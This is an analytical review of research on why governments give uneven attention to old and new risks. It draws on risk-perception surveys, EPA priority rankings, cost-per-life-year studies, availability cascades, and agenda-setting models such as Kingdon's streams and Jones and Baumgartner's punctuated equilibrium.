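Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of perceived risk had hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their results on newness are mixed. When they predicted perceived risk from all nine scales at once, each one-point step towards "new" went with 14.4 more points of risk, on a scale where the averages ran from 17 to 77. But each step towards "not known to those exposed" went with 17.3 fewer points, and hazards that seem new usually also seem poorly known, so the two largely offset each other. When they combined the scales into two dimensions,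 a step towards unfamiliarity lowered perceived risk by about as much as an equal step up in dread raised it. Estimates for single scales are fragile when nine overlapping scales are fitted to only 30 hazards. All 30 had also been around for at least 35 years by 2013, so the list is a weak test of newness.

Nuclear power provides better evidence. In 1978 it stood out as extremely unfamiliar, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 hazards for unfamiliarity. It still came second in perceived risk, behind handguns. People had become used to nuclear power without becoming much less afraid of it, as one would expect if dread was the main cause of the fear. The samples were small and drawn from different populations, though, and the Fukushima accident of 2011 may have revived fears that were fading.

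Familiarity may matter more for what risks people will accept. Slovic and colleagues thought that familiarity, like control and fairness, affects how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Between 1978 and 2013, the share of judgments that a hazard "should be safer" fell from 50% to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute this partly to hazards becoming safer and partly to people getting used to them, but their data cannot separate the two.

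Unfamiliarity has its clearest effect after an accident. The Oregon group asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some had ordinary causes, such as a bus that skidded on ice and killed 27 people. Others suggested that nobody had the hazard under control, such as a mysterious illness that killed ten recombinant DNA workers. The grief the women attributed to an accident depended on the number of deaths. How worried they would be, and how much money and effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat, depended on how much they learned from the accident about future danger, regardless of the number of deaths.

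In a second study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning to society. The ratings correlated 0.71 with the unfamiliarity dimension and 0.58 with dread. This is the only place in the Oregon data where unfamiliarity was a stronger predictor than dread. DNA technology was among the hazards the researchers chose because people found them both unfamiliar and dreadful. If a few laboratory workers had died from recombinant DNA in 1977, their deaths would probably have caused far more alarm than the three or so deaths a year from ordinary laboratory infections.

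These findings come from questionnaires filled in by ordinary people, and the researchers wanted to survey legislators and journalists next. The findings are also mostly about averages. When the researchers compared individuals on one hazard at a time, the typical correlation between dread and perceived risk fell to 0.19. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that such studies ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears.

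### Why Congress regulated new risks more strictly

Lawmakers can treat old hazards more leniently than new ones even when nobody is frightened. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that Congress had done this across most of American health and safety law. Congress generally chose standard setting for old risks, which lets a company operate until an agency tells it to change something. It generally chose screening for new risks, which requires a company to get permission before it starts. Federal agencies therefore set standards for cars but screened new aircraft, and set standards for burning coal but screened new nuclear plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) screened new pesticides and mostly left the old ones alone.

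The procedures treat equally dangerous hazards differently. An agency that sets standards has to show that a risk is significant. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a cause of cancer, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not shown that the risk was significant. A screening agency can refuse permission simply because it does not know whether a product is safe. Screening also makes the company pay for the evidence. In Huber's example, a manufacturer will never submit a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests but would earn only $19 million, even if the pesticide is completely safe.

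Delay also hurts companies with new products, because it postpones their income, but helps those with old ones, because it postpones cleanup costs. Laws on old risks usually limit the costs regulators can impose on an industry. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a cotton dust standard that OSHA estimated would leave 15% of textile workers with lung disease, because the law required only what the industry could afford.

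Huber considered several explanations for this double standard. He doubted that old risks were better understood, since experts were still uncertain about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He also doubted that fear of rare catastrophes explained it, because old technologies cause catastrophes too. He found it somewhat more plausible that established industrial states were protecting themselves from competition with newer ones. But he thought the main reason was that Congress believed new risks were cheaper to regulate. Cleaning up an old factory costs its owners money and may deprive customers of products they are used to, and both groups complain. When regulators keep a new product off the market, the people who would have benefited from it do not know what they have lost.

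Huber's argument about novelty does not depend on alarm, and his examples of statutes are strong evidence for it. His conclusion that the system makes life more dangerous is less secure, because it assumes that new products are usually safer than the ones they replace, which he asserts more than he demonstrates. Keeping a hazard out may also be cheaper than removing it later, though Huber is right that the losses from keeping products out can be large, as when patients wait years for a drug already approved in other countries.

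His political explanation does not fully account for recombinant DNA. The technology was new, but biologists were already using it, knew what they stood to lose, and lobbied effectively against the bills of 1977. Congress can most easily restrict a new technology before it has organised users.

A government could also regulate new risks more strictly and still give most of its attention to old ones. Applicants do much of the work when new technologies are screened, while setting a standard for an old hazard can take an agency years of research and litigation.

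### What the EPA's staff thought it should be working on

For its report *Unfinished Business* (1987), the EPA asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems. Separate groups ranked the problems by four kinds of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damage to crops and property. They relied heavily on professional judgment because the data on many problems were poor.

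The ranking did not match what the agency was doing. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reported that problems the officials considered relatively low in risk, such as contamination from hazardous waste sites, were getting a great deal of public attention and federal money. Indoor air pollution and pesticides, which the officials considered riskier, were getting much less.

The officials also compared their ranking with opinion polls. The public was highly concerned about chemical waste, water pollution, and accidents and air pollution at chemical plants. People were moderately concerned about pesticides and unsafe drinking water, and had little concern about global warming, consumer products and indoor air quality. The agency's programmes were closer to the public's ranking than to its own staff's.

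The problems that got too much attention were not the newer hazards, as they should have been if novelty were responsible. Industry had been burying chemical waste for decades, though the public discovered it only in the late 1970s. Global warming was near the bottom of public concern in 1987, when most Americans had barely heard of it. Indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, had come to wide notice only a few years earlier, and the EPA's staff considered it one of the larger cancer risks.

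Dread fits the pattern better. Exposure to chemical waste is involuntary and hard to detect, people associate it with cancer, and there is a company to blame. Radon also causes cancer, but it occurs naturally and enters people's own homes. This is an interpretation, since the EPA's staff did not measure dread.

Law was another cause. GAO pointed out that the EPA's authority came from about a dozen statutes with different philosophies and standards, which left it little freedom to shift effort between problems. Once Congress had passed a law on waste sites, the agency had to carry it out even if its staff thought indoor air mattered more. Downs had expected programmes to outlast the public interest that produced them, and here their survival helped keep priorities where an earlier alarm had put them.

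The officials ranked the risks that remained with existing controls in place, and noted that some were low because the agency was working on them. The ranking therefore does not prove that the agency had its priorities wrong. If the agency moved its staff away from every low-risk problem, the risks might return. This was one reason the officials called the focus on such problems "not necessarily inappropriate."

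Deciding which risks deserve more attention requires knowing how much good another hour of work on each would do, and the EPA's 1987 ranking could not show this. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the agency's outside Science Advisory Board, moved in that direction by recommending that the EPA direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing risk.

### The cost of a year of life

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early death in the United States. They adjusted the estimates to make them comparable and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

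| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxins would save about 147 years through medical care, or 58 by preventing injuries.

The gap is too large for errors in single estimates to explain. However, the collection is not a record of spending, because it includes any measure that somebody had analysed, whether or not a government adopted it. Economists also tend to analyse the measures that people are arguing about. And a cost per year of life counts only deaths, although controls on toxins prevent illness and protect wildlife too. If half the benefit of a typical toxin control lay outside the death count, its adjusted cost per year of life would still be about 70 times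 that of a typical medical measure.

The figures provide little support for a novelty effect. The median doesn't measure how new the toxins were, and the examples suggest dread as the explanation. In one example from the same research, published by NCPA, a free-market think tank, the United States was spending $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. This would save at most one life every ten years, at a cost of $5.4 million for each year of life. Refining phosphorus is an old industry, but people dread radiation and cancer.

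Another of NCPA's examples, seat belts on school buses, involved an old, familiar product and a danger to children. NCPA's figure of $2.8 million per year of life saved cannot be right, because NCPA also says the belts would cost $1.6 million a year and save one child a year. Even if that child lived only one more year, the cost would be $1.6 million per year of life saved.

Experiments on fear suggest why people would accept such costs. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes one in which people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times larger. In another experiment, people asked for about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance of getting it was 1% or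 100%. Arsenic is one of the oldest known poisons, so novelty does not explain the arsenic result. If lawmakers think the same way, they may make the same decisions whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, even though that difference can determine where an hour of work would do the most good.

### How alarm spreads

Questionnaire ratings show what individuals fear, but not how those fears become a national issue. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a general explanation for why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications engineering, where a signal gains or loses strength as it passes through relays.

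1. An accident occurs, or somebody publishes a warning, and information about a hazard begins to circulate.
2. Scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends pass it on. Each of them emphasises some parts and leaves out others. The effect depends on how much information there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what the words and images bring to mind.
3. People interpret what they hear. They use mental shortcuts, they consult their own values and the groups they belong to, and they ask whether the event is a sign of worse to come.
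4. They act on it by avoiding a product, protesting or pressing officials for new rules.
5. The effects spread, like ripples, from the people directly involved to the company, then to its whole industry, and sometimes to other technologies.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, and experts expected it to cause few if any later cancers. But reporters covered it heavily, specialists disagreed in public about what was happening inside the reactor, and many people took it as evidence that engineers did not fully understand their own technology. According to Slovic and colleagues, the accident led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and reduced operation of reactors around the world, which together were far more expensive than the accident itself.

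Signals can also weaken as they spread. A homeowner who learns about radon may see no one to blame, hear little about it from neighbours and do nothing. The framework is useful for describing such cases, but because it allows signals to either strengthen or weaken, it can fit any outcome, which is a weakness. Kasperson and colleagues named the stages but gave no rule for which hazards would get through them. The Oregon findings on accidents partly fill this gap by suggesting that the signal from an accident will spread furthest when the hazard is both dreaded and unfamiliar. Other researchers later tested the framework on genetically modified food.

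The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more specific mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose one resident of a town says publicly that a factory is causing cancer. A neighbour who knows nothing about the factory takes this as evidence and repeats it. A third person hears both and counts two independent opinions, although the neighbour only copied the first resident. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to seem indifferent to people with cancer. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and so makes it seem more likely, which leads to more repetition.

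Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call the activists who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". In a cascade, public talk may overstate what people privately believe. A legislator who looks at letters, newspapers and crowded meetings may therefore think an alarm has far more independent support than it does.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried about 21,000 tons of chemical waste there in the 1940s and early 1950s, then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. A school and houses were built on and around the site. In the late 1970s chemicals seeped into basements, local reporters investigated, and Lois Gibbs, whose son went to the school, organised her neighbours. State and federal officials declared an emergency in August 1978 and moved the nearest families out.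 In May 1980 the EPA announced the results of a small study that reported chromosome damage in residents. Other scientists criticised it for lacking a proper comparison group, but within days President Carter declared a second emergency, which allowed hundreds more families to leave. That December, Congress passed the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein read the alarm over Love Canal as a cascade, in which fear fed on itself although no one had good evidence of serious harm to health. Sunstein and Zeckhauser still listed it as an example of overreaction in 2011. The residents' defenders reply that the contamination was real, that officials had been slow to respond, and that the early studies were too small to detect anything but a very large increase in disease. New York's health department later followed former residents and found more premature births than expected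 among children born there before the evacuation, which weakens the claim that the contamination did no harm. But a modest excess in a small population is weak evidence, and the health effects remain disputed.

The dispute over health may matter less for national priorities than it seems, because even if officials were right to move families away from chemicals in their basements, Congress could still have been wrong to give waste sites across the country so much money compared with indoor air. Either way, the waste was already more than twenty years old when it became news.

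Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by drawing attention to dangers that officials have ignored. To limit the harmful ones, they propose a public scientific database and better insulation of civil servants from sudden public demands. The database would help people check rumours, but it would do little for those who keep quiet for fear of their neighbours' disapproval. Insulating officials could do more harm, because without pressure from residents, officials in Niagara Falls might have left families living over the waste for longer.

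### Values that death counts leave out

Many risk researchers reject the assumption, made in much of the argument so far, that the experts' ranking is correct and the public's is a mistake. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, risks of equal size need not cause equal concern, because people may believe that certain individuals deserve special protection or that some kinds of injury are especially bad. In *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a National Research Council committee, Fischhoff argues that it is misleading to describe these disputes as a contest between "actual" and "perceived" risk.

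Consent and fairness are the clearest examples. A mountaineer chooses a danger and enjoys the climb, while a family living next to a chemical dump did not choose the danger and gets nothing in return. A person can think a death caused by the dump is worse than a death from climbing without misjudging the probability of either. James Watson made a similar point when he refused to accept deaths from tumour-virus research among people who had no part in it.

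Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope tried to show how such values could enter a calculation. Slovic and colleagues describe their method, which scores each technology on several components, including deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, dread and unfamiliarity. It then adds the scores together according to how much each component matters:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here R is the overall risk, each x is the score on one component, and each w is the weight people give that component. The weights can change which technology ranks as riskier. Suppose an old technology scores 60 for deaths and 10 for dread, and a new one scores 20 for deaths and 80 for dread. If deaths get 80% of the weight, the old technology is riskier, by 50 to 32. If the two components count equally, the new one is riskier, by 50 to 35. The two are equally risky when deaths get about 64% of the weight.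 Scientists have no special authority to choose the weights, and Slovic and colleagues call defining risk "a political act."

This reply justifies only part of the public's ranking. Evidence can count against a belief that a reactor accident would kill 100,000 people. People who offer the same amount of money to remove a small risk and one ten times as large are not expressing a coherent value, since they would presumably not want officials to ignore the difference. It is also hard to separate values from mistakes in a questionnaire. Danger to future generations affected people's ratings when researchers asked about it, but nobody brought it up when Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell let people describe their concerns in their own words.

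Unfamiliarity is harder to defend as a value than consent or fairness. A death from a new chemical is no worse for the victim than a death from an old one. The best reason to give unfamiliarity some weight is that little is known about a new hazard, so research can change the estimate a great deal. An hour of official work may therefore be worth more early on, as it was with recombinant DNA, where a few years of experiments on the K-12 strain of *E. coli* did more to settle the safety question than the debate at Asilomar had. By the same reasoning, the extra attention should end once the research is done.

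## How governments ration attention: agenda models from 1984 to 2005

A hazard can frighten people for years without any legislature acting on it. Between 1984 and 2005, American political scientists and sociologists developed several models of how problems reach officials and why a government may ignore a problem for decades, then act within months. Most of these models treat old and new problems alike, so they are a useful check on the idea that novelty itself wins attention.

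### Problems, proposals and politics

Between 1976 and 1979 the political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others who worked on US health and transport policy. He wanted to know why their attention moved from one subject to another. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run through government at the same time and mostly independently of one another.

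- *Problems.* Officials learn that something is wrong from statistics they watch routinely, from complaints about existing programmes, and from focusing events, which are sudden, visible events such as accidents. In 1967 the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio collapsed and killed 46 people. Congress called for national bridge inspection standards the next year.
- *Proposals.* Specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups develop ideas and circulate them, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. The ideas that last are the ones that look workable and affordable and suit the specialists' values.
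- *Politics.* Elections, changes of administration, the national mood and organised pressure affect what officials are willing to take up.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three streams. One of Kingdon's cases is the health maintenance organisation, a prepaid medical plan. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a response to the rising cost of public health insurance. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, was already promoting prepaid care, and after he met officials his idea quickly became administration policy.

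Policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail and give up, or when the event that alarmed them fades. For a new technology, the stream of proposals is probably the weakest, because there are few specialists and nobody has tried any rules. Recombinant DNA was unusual because the NIH guidelines gave Congress a ready proposal in 1977, but the window still closed.

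People who warn about anticipated risks have trouble using focusing events, because they have no accident to point to if the technology has not hurt anyone. Even a disaster may change little. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that events had more effect on policy where organised experts and advocates were ready to use them. Such groups existed for earthquakes but largely not for hurricanes.

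Advocates for a risk that hasn't caused an accident can use another event to draw attention to it. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 1992 that this happened with global warming. Scientists had warned about it for years with little public response until the American heat and drought of 1988 made it a major public issue. One hot summer is poor evidence about the climate, so the drought mainly made people more willing to listen. Ungar also found that audiences become less receptive once concern about the event eases.

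### Limited room and fresh drama

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in what they called public arenas, such as newspapers, congressional committees, courts, films, charitable foundations and churches. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity". A newspaper has only so many columns, for example, and a foundation only so much money. A problem that succeeds in one arena tends to spread to others, because the people who run the arenas watch each other.

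Most problems never get that far. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, summarise the result as a hierarchy. A few problems become celebrities. A larger group gets some attention, and professionals and activists work to keep those problems alive. Most stay on the margins.

Hilgartner and Bosk proposed five principles that decide which problems win, as Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008), explains:

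1. Advocates present the problem dramatically.
2. They keep finding new ways to connect it with current events, because audiences tire of repeated messages.
3. Powerful political or economic interests adopt it.
4. It suits the working routines of the arena, such as a newsroom's idea of a story.
5. It touches on a wide cultural concern.

The second principle favors new messages, even about old problems. Road safety campaigners can supply a new kind of victim or a striking new statistic. A new technology has an advantage at first because each advance supplies another story, but it loses that advantage as the stories start to sound alike. Its advocates and critics then have to redefine the problem, which fits Hilgartner and Bosk's expectation that problems would be redefined in successive waves as they compete to stay in view. The third principle may work against warnings about a new technology,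 because investors usually have more to gain from sponsoring claims about its promise.

Maratea looked at whether the internet had loosened the limits on attention. Blogs have practically unlimited space, and they let outsiders publish claims within minutes. But the extra space didn't give readers more time. Almost 90% of blogs got fewer than 100 visits a day, and journalists and politicians mostly read the same few prominent ones.

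Some evidence suggests that problems do not strictly compete for attention. *Situation or Social Problem*, a content analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, found that only some of the coverage presented homelessness as a problem that needed public action. Not all news space goes to social problems, so one problem can gain coverage without another losing it. This applies less to a congressional committee, where a day spent on one subject is not available for another. Whether attention to a new technology comes at the expense of older harms may therefore depend on the arena.

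### Long calm and sudden bursts

In the mid-1950s, many Americans expected nuclear reactors to produce electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, according to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), Americans were just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. The paper became their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium. The theory holds that most policies stay nearly the same for long periods and then change a great deal in a short time.

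Congress had put nuclear power under the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee oversaw the commission. Baumgartner and Jones call such an arrangement a policy monopoly. It depends on an institution with sole charge of the subject and on a simple favourable image, in this case economic progress guided by experts. As long as outsiders accept the image, they see no reason to get involved. Jones and Baumgartner add that the specialists in charge filter out information that does not fit. Officials promoting reactors in the name of scientific progress treated environmental questions as irrelevant, as did officials promoting pesticides.

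From the late 1960s, critics of nuclear power talked about radiation, accidents and damage to rivers, and its public image became divided. Each new concern gave another body a reason to intervene. A court could rule on environmental procedure, a state could object to a site, and a committee responsible for energy or the environment could hold its own hearings. Opponents who failed in one of these places tried another. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave responsibility for safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1977 it dissolved the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly thirty years after 1978.

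The change in image was only one cause, since rising construction costs and slowing demand for electricity in the 1970s would have cut orders even if everyone had still admired the technology. The contrast in the 1991 proposal is also a little too sharp, because polls still found majorities in favour of more reactors until about the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The specialists' control had broken down before then, which supports the theory's claim that who gets involved matters at least as much as what the public thinks.

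The timing of public scrutiny of nuclear power doesn't fit a simple novelty effect well. Newness seems to have helped the promoters first. When nuclear power was newest, it got plenty of money and official encouragement, and its dangers got little public scrutiny. That scrutiny came when the first American commercial plant had been running for more than ten years.

Bursts of attention can begin with enthusiasm or criticism, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes waves of both. Enthusiasm for atomic energy led to a commission that promoted it, and criticism led to the regulator that replaced the commission. Both bodies outlived the attention that created them. Downs had expected programmes started while interest is high to last in this way. Baumgartner and Jones attribute this to a new agency's staff, budget and circle of interested groups, and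 to the new group of specialists who take over the subject when the public stops watching.

Crime policy shows how quickly the process can run. Baumgartner and colleagues compared press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings. All three rose together in the late 1960s, when crime was rising and riots hit many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues do not single out one measure as leading the others, because each reinforced the rest. They call this positive feedback, in which a small change leads to larger ones. Policy monopolies normally work by negative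 feedback, which dampens changes as a thermostat does.

Other research has found similar bursts in American policy on drug approval, firearms, education and hospital charges. But the political scientist Robert Wood found that groups in open conflict over federal land management sometimes handled the conflict well enough to avoid such a disruption. Even when an issue reaches the agenda, opponents can still block reform at the decision stage, as they did with the recombinant DNA bills.

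### An ideal decision-maker and a real one

Punctuated equilibrium described bursts but did not say much about how an official chooses. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, tried to supply this with a mathematical model of decisions. They began with the older theory of incrementalism, according to which this year's policy is last year's with a small adjustment:

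Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

P is the policy, such as a budget, t is the year, and e is a random adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, the adjustments over many years will follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most changes will be moderate and very large ones will be extremely rare. Steady growth, such as the typical American programme's growth of about 4% a year after 1947, only moves the centre of the curve.

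Officials in the model already receive more reports than they can use, and their task is to combine them. An ideal decision-maker would treat the reports as indicators of how bad a problem is, give each a weight according to its relevance and reliability, and add them up:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₖIₖ

Each I is an indicator, each w is its weight, and L is the overall index. The change in policy is proportional to L, apart from random error. Jones and Baumgartner note that the weights need not be equal, provided they do not differ wildly.

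They argue that real officials tend to fix on one indicator and neglect the others, a habit they call "indicator lock". If five indicators of a problem stand at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, where 9 is alarming, the response depends heavily on which one officials are watching.

| Weights | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every indicator | 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9) | 2.6 |
| 0.8 on one of the calm indicators, 0.05 on each of the others | 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) | 1.4 |
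| 0.8 on the alarming indicator, 0.05 on each of the others | 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) | 7.4 |

Officials who focus on a calm indicator respond with 1.4, a little over half the equally weighted index. If a scandal or an accident shifts their attention to the alarming indicator, the response jumps to 7.4, almost three times the index, even though none of the five indicators has changed.

Jones and Baumgartner's example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. American policymakers had plenty of information that something was wrong at the prison but treated it as irrelevant to the occupation. Then newspapers and television showed photographs of the abuse, and policymakers could no longer ignore it.

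### What the simulations show

To test the idea, Jones and Baumgartner generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, using deliberately irregular distributions. They added the indicators up in two ways and measured the kurtosis of the results, which rises when a distribution has more extreme values than a bell curve. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.0. Equal weights gave 2.94, almost the same as a bell curve. Giving one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each raised kurtosis to 5.65. This second distribution had a tall peak of tiny changes, few moderate ones, and long tails of very large ones.

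This simulation tests only part of the theory, because the favoured indicator stays the same throughout and attention never shifts. The result also depends on the favoured indicator being irregular. If all five indicators were independent and followed bell curves, their weighted sum would follow one too, whatever the weights. A weight of 0.8 may also be reasonable, for example if four indicators measure minor nuisances and the fifth measures the chance of a catastrophe. A careful official might then give the fifth 0.8 every year, and 7.4 would be the right response and 2.6 too small. Jones and Baumgartner set aside how officials should choose the weights, so their model can show that responses are jumpy, but showing that they are too large requires an outside benchmark.

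A second set of simulations added the difficulty of getting anything through political institutions. A proposal has to survive committees, two chambers and a president, and opponents will try to block it at each stage. Jones and Baumgartner represented the effect by cubing the signal, which shrinks a signal of 0.5 to 0.125 and increases a signal of 2 to 8. They cubed it once for the limits of human attention and again for the institutions. The inputs followed a bell curve, with a kurtosis of 3.0. The first cube raised it to 36 and the second to 977. The exact figures mean little because the cube was an arbitrary choice, but several other curves also produced high kurtosis.

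The political scientist James Stimson helped them build a version that runs over time. Each year a random signal arrives. If the signal plus any pressure left over from earlier years exceeds a threshold, the government responds fully. Otherwise it responds to only a fraction, and the rest carries over. Pressure can also fall when the signals change direction, as when a worry fades.

For example, suppose a problem sends a signal of 1 every year, and the government responds to only 0.4 of it unless the new signal plus the backlog reaches a threshold of 3. In each of the first four years 0.6 goes unanswered, so the backlog grows to 2.4. In the fifth year the new signal brings the total to 3.4, and the government deals with all of it at once. That response is more than three times too large for that year's signal, but the total response over the five years (4 × 0.4 + 3.4 = 5) exactly matches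 the total signal.

A sudden rush of laws can therefore be an overreaction, like that of the official who jumps from 1.4 to 7.4, or a late response to problems that already needed one. Critics cannot tell which it is by looking only at the year of the rush.

Over a million simulated years, the version with a high threshold produced a distribution with a tall peak and long tails. With no threshold, or with full response to every signal, the distribution was a bell curve. Even the high-threshold distribution was less extreme than the federal budget's, and Jones and Baumgartner attributed the difference to human factors that this version left out.

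### The federal budget from 1947 to 2003

The budget test used the amounts Congress authorised agencies to spend in fiscal years 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. The Office of Management and Budget divides federal work into 76 categories. Baumgartner and colleagues dropped 16 that were mainly financial and calculated the yearly percentage change in each of the remaining 60.

Compared with a bell curve, there were too many changes close to zero, too few moderate ones and far too many very large ones. More of the very large changes were increases than cuts. The mismatch remained even when the researchers fitted the curve without the top 5% of outliers. Other scholars found the same pattern in the budgets of Britain, Germany, Danish local authorities, American cities and Texas school districts.

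This is good evidence that budgets change in sudden jumps, and it counts strongly against incrementalism as a full account of budgeting. It is weaker evidence about what causes the jumps. Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside events cannot explain the pattern, because many separate events would add up to a bell curve. That holds only if the events are fairly independent. A world war or a financial crisis pushes dozens of indicators in the same direction at once, so even an ideal decision-maker might make very large changes more often than a bell curve predicts. There is some support for an internal cause, since James True found that domestic politics influenced defence spending more than the break-up of the Soviet Union did.

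The budget data cannot show whether new problems did better than old ones, because the categories cover broad purposes and nobody coded them by how old the problems in them were. Percentages also make growth in small programmes look large. A programme that goes from $10 million to $50 million has grown by 400%, while a $10 billion programme that gains the same $40 million has grown by 0.4%. Some of the largest increases in the chart may only reflect small starting budgets.

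### Novelty or only unevenness

For a new technology, the 2005 model implies neglect followed by overshoot. Suppose the fifth indicator in the example measures the danger from a new technology, and it rises from 1 to 9 over several years. The equally weighted index rises from 1 to 2.6, but officials who are watching an indicator that stays at 1 raise their response only from 1 to 1.4. When an accident or a campaign makes them look at the technology, their response jumps to 7.4, and the agency they create that year remains.

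The formula has no term for the age of a problem, so an old hazard that officials had overlooked would follow the same sequence as a new technology. With a novelty bias, the response would instead start above the index and fall towards it as the technology became familiar.

If anything, the model suggests that new hazards are at a disadvantage, a point its inventors do not discuss. Governments count road deaths every year, so an official who relies on routine statistics will notice them, but nobody publishes an annual figure for a danger that has never occurred. A new hazard first gains weight through a forecast or an advocate, and an official has good reason to distrust both.

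Jones and Baumgartner also simulated a quicker kind of alarm, representing human attention by a square root, which enlarges weak signals and shrinks strong ones. This is roughly how officials drawn to novelty would behave, reacting at the first hint of a problem and responding less and less as it grew. Jones and Baumgartner thought delay was more common, but said they could not be certain. Kurtosis in this simulation was 2.5, below that of a bell curve, but it rose to 7.5 when they passed the same quick reactions through the institutional stage. So a government may be slow to act even when its officials are alarmed early on.

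The recombinant DNA dispute fits this last combination fairly well. NIH, which could act without a vote in Congress, issued its guidelines within two years, while Congress passed nothing. The dispute does not fit the pattern of neglect followed by overshoot, since concern began within about two years of the first experiments, before anyone had been harmed. The model can explain the case if the signal was strong and the threshold at NIH was low. But nobody had measured either beforehand, and the model could also have explained a slow response after the fact, so the case is weak evidence for it.

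Uneven attention can also look like a novelty bias to people who study only the problems that reached the agenda. They can easily attribute a new technology's first burst of attention to its newness. When an old hazard gets a burst, people describe it as reform or a response to scandal, though the mechanism may be the same. Testing for a novelty bias also requires looking at new technologies that never got a burst, which are much harder to find.

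### Fields without settled experts and committees

Policy monopolies and specialist communities take time to form. Political scientists call the network of officials, experts and interest groups around a subject a policy subsystem. They have mostly studied subsystems that are at least ten years old and have their own specialised organisations, government units and laws. Since about 2008, some researchers have studied nascent subsystems, which form around subjects that have little policy history and whose advocates have only recently become active.

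Karin Ingold, Manuel Fischer and Paul Cairney (2017) studied the debate over fracking, then a new policy field, in Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They found that participants had trouble working out who shared their views and relied more on people they already knew from earlier disputes. Alliances in new fields are often loose, and opponents cooperate more than they do in established fields, perhaps because they have not yet discovered how far they disagree.

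In an established field, newspapers, legislators and lobbyists argue over a familiar set of problems and remedies. They agree less about what the subject is in a new field, and may discuss different problems altogether, partly because each group takes its case wherever it expects the most support. Germany's debate about AI between November 2017 and November 2019, the year before and the year after the government adopted a national strategy, was somewhere between the two. Newspapers, members of parliament and the organisations that answered a government consultation all gave a prominent place to technology, commerce and education, but they favoured different remedies. Newspapers mostly discussed regulation and action by private bodies, members of parliament stressed investment and education, and respondents to the consultation stressed education and regulation. Civil rights and health were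 more prominent in the press than in the other two. The debates seemed to grow more alike over the two years, but that is a short time in which to judge.

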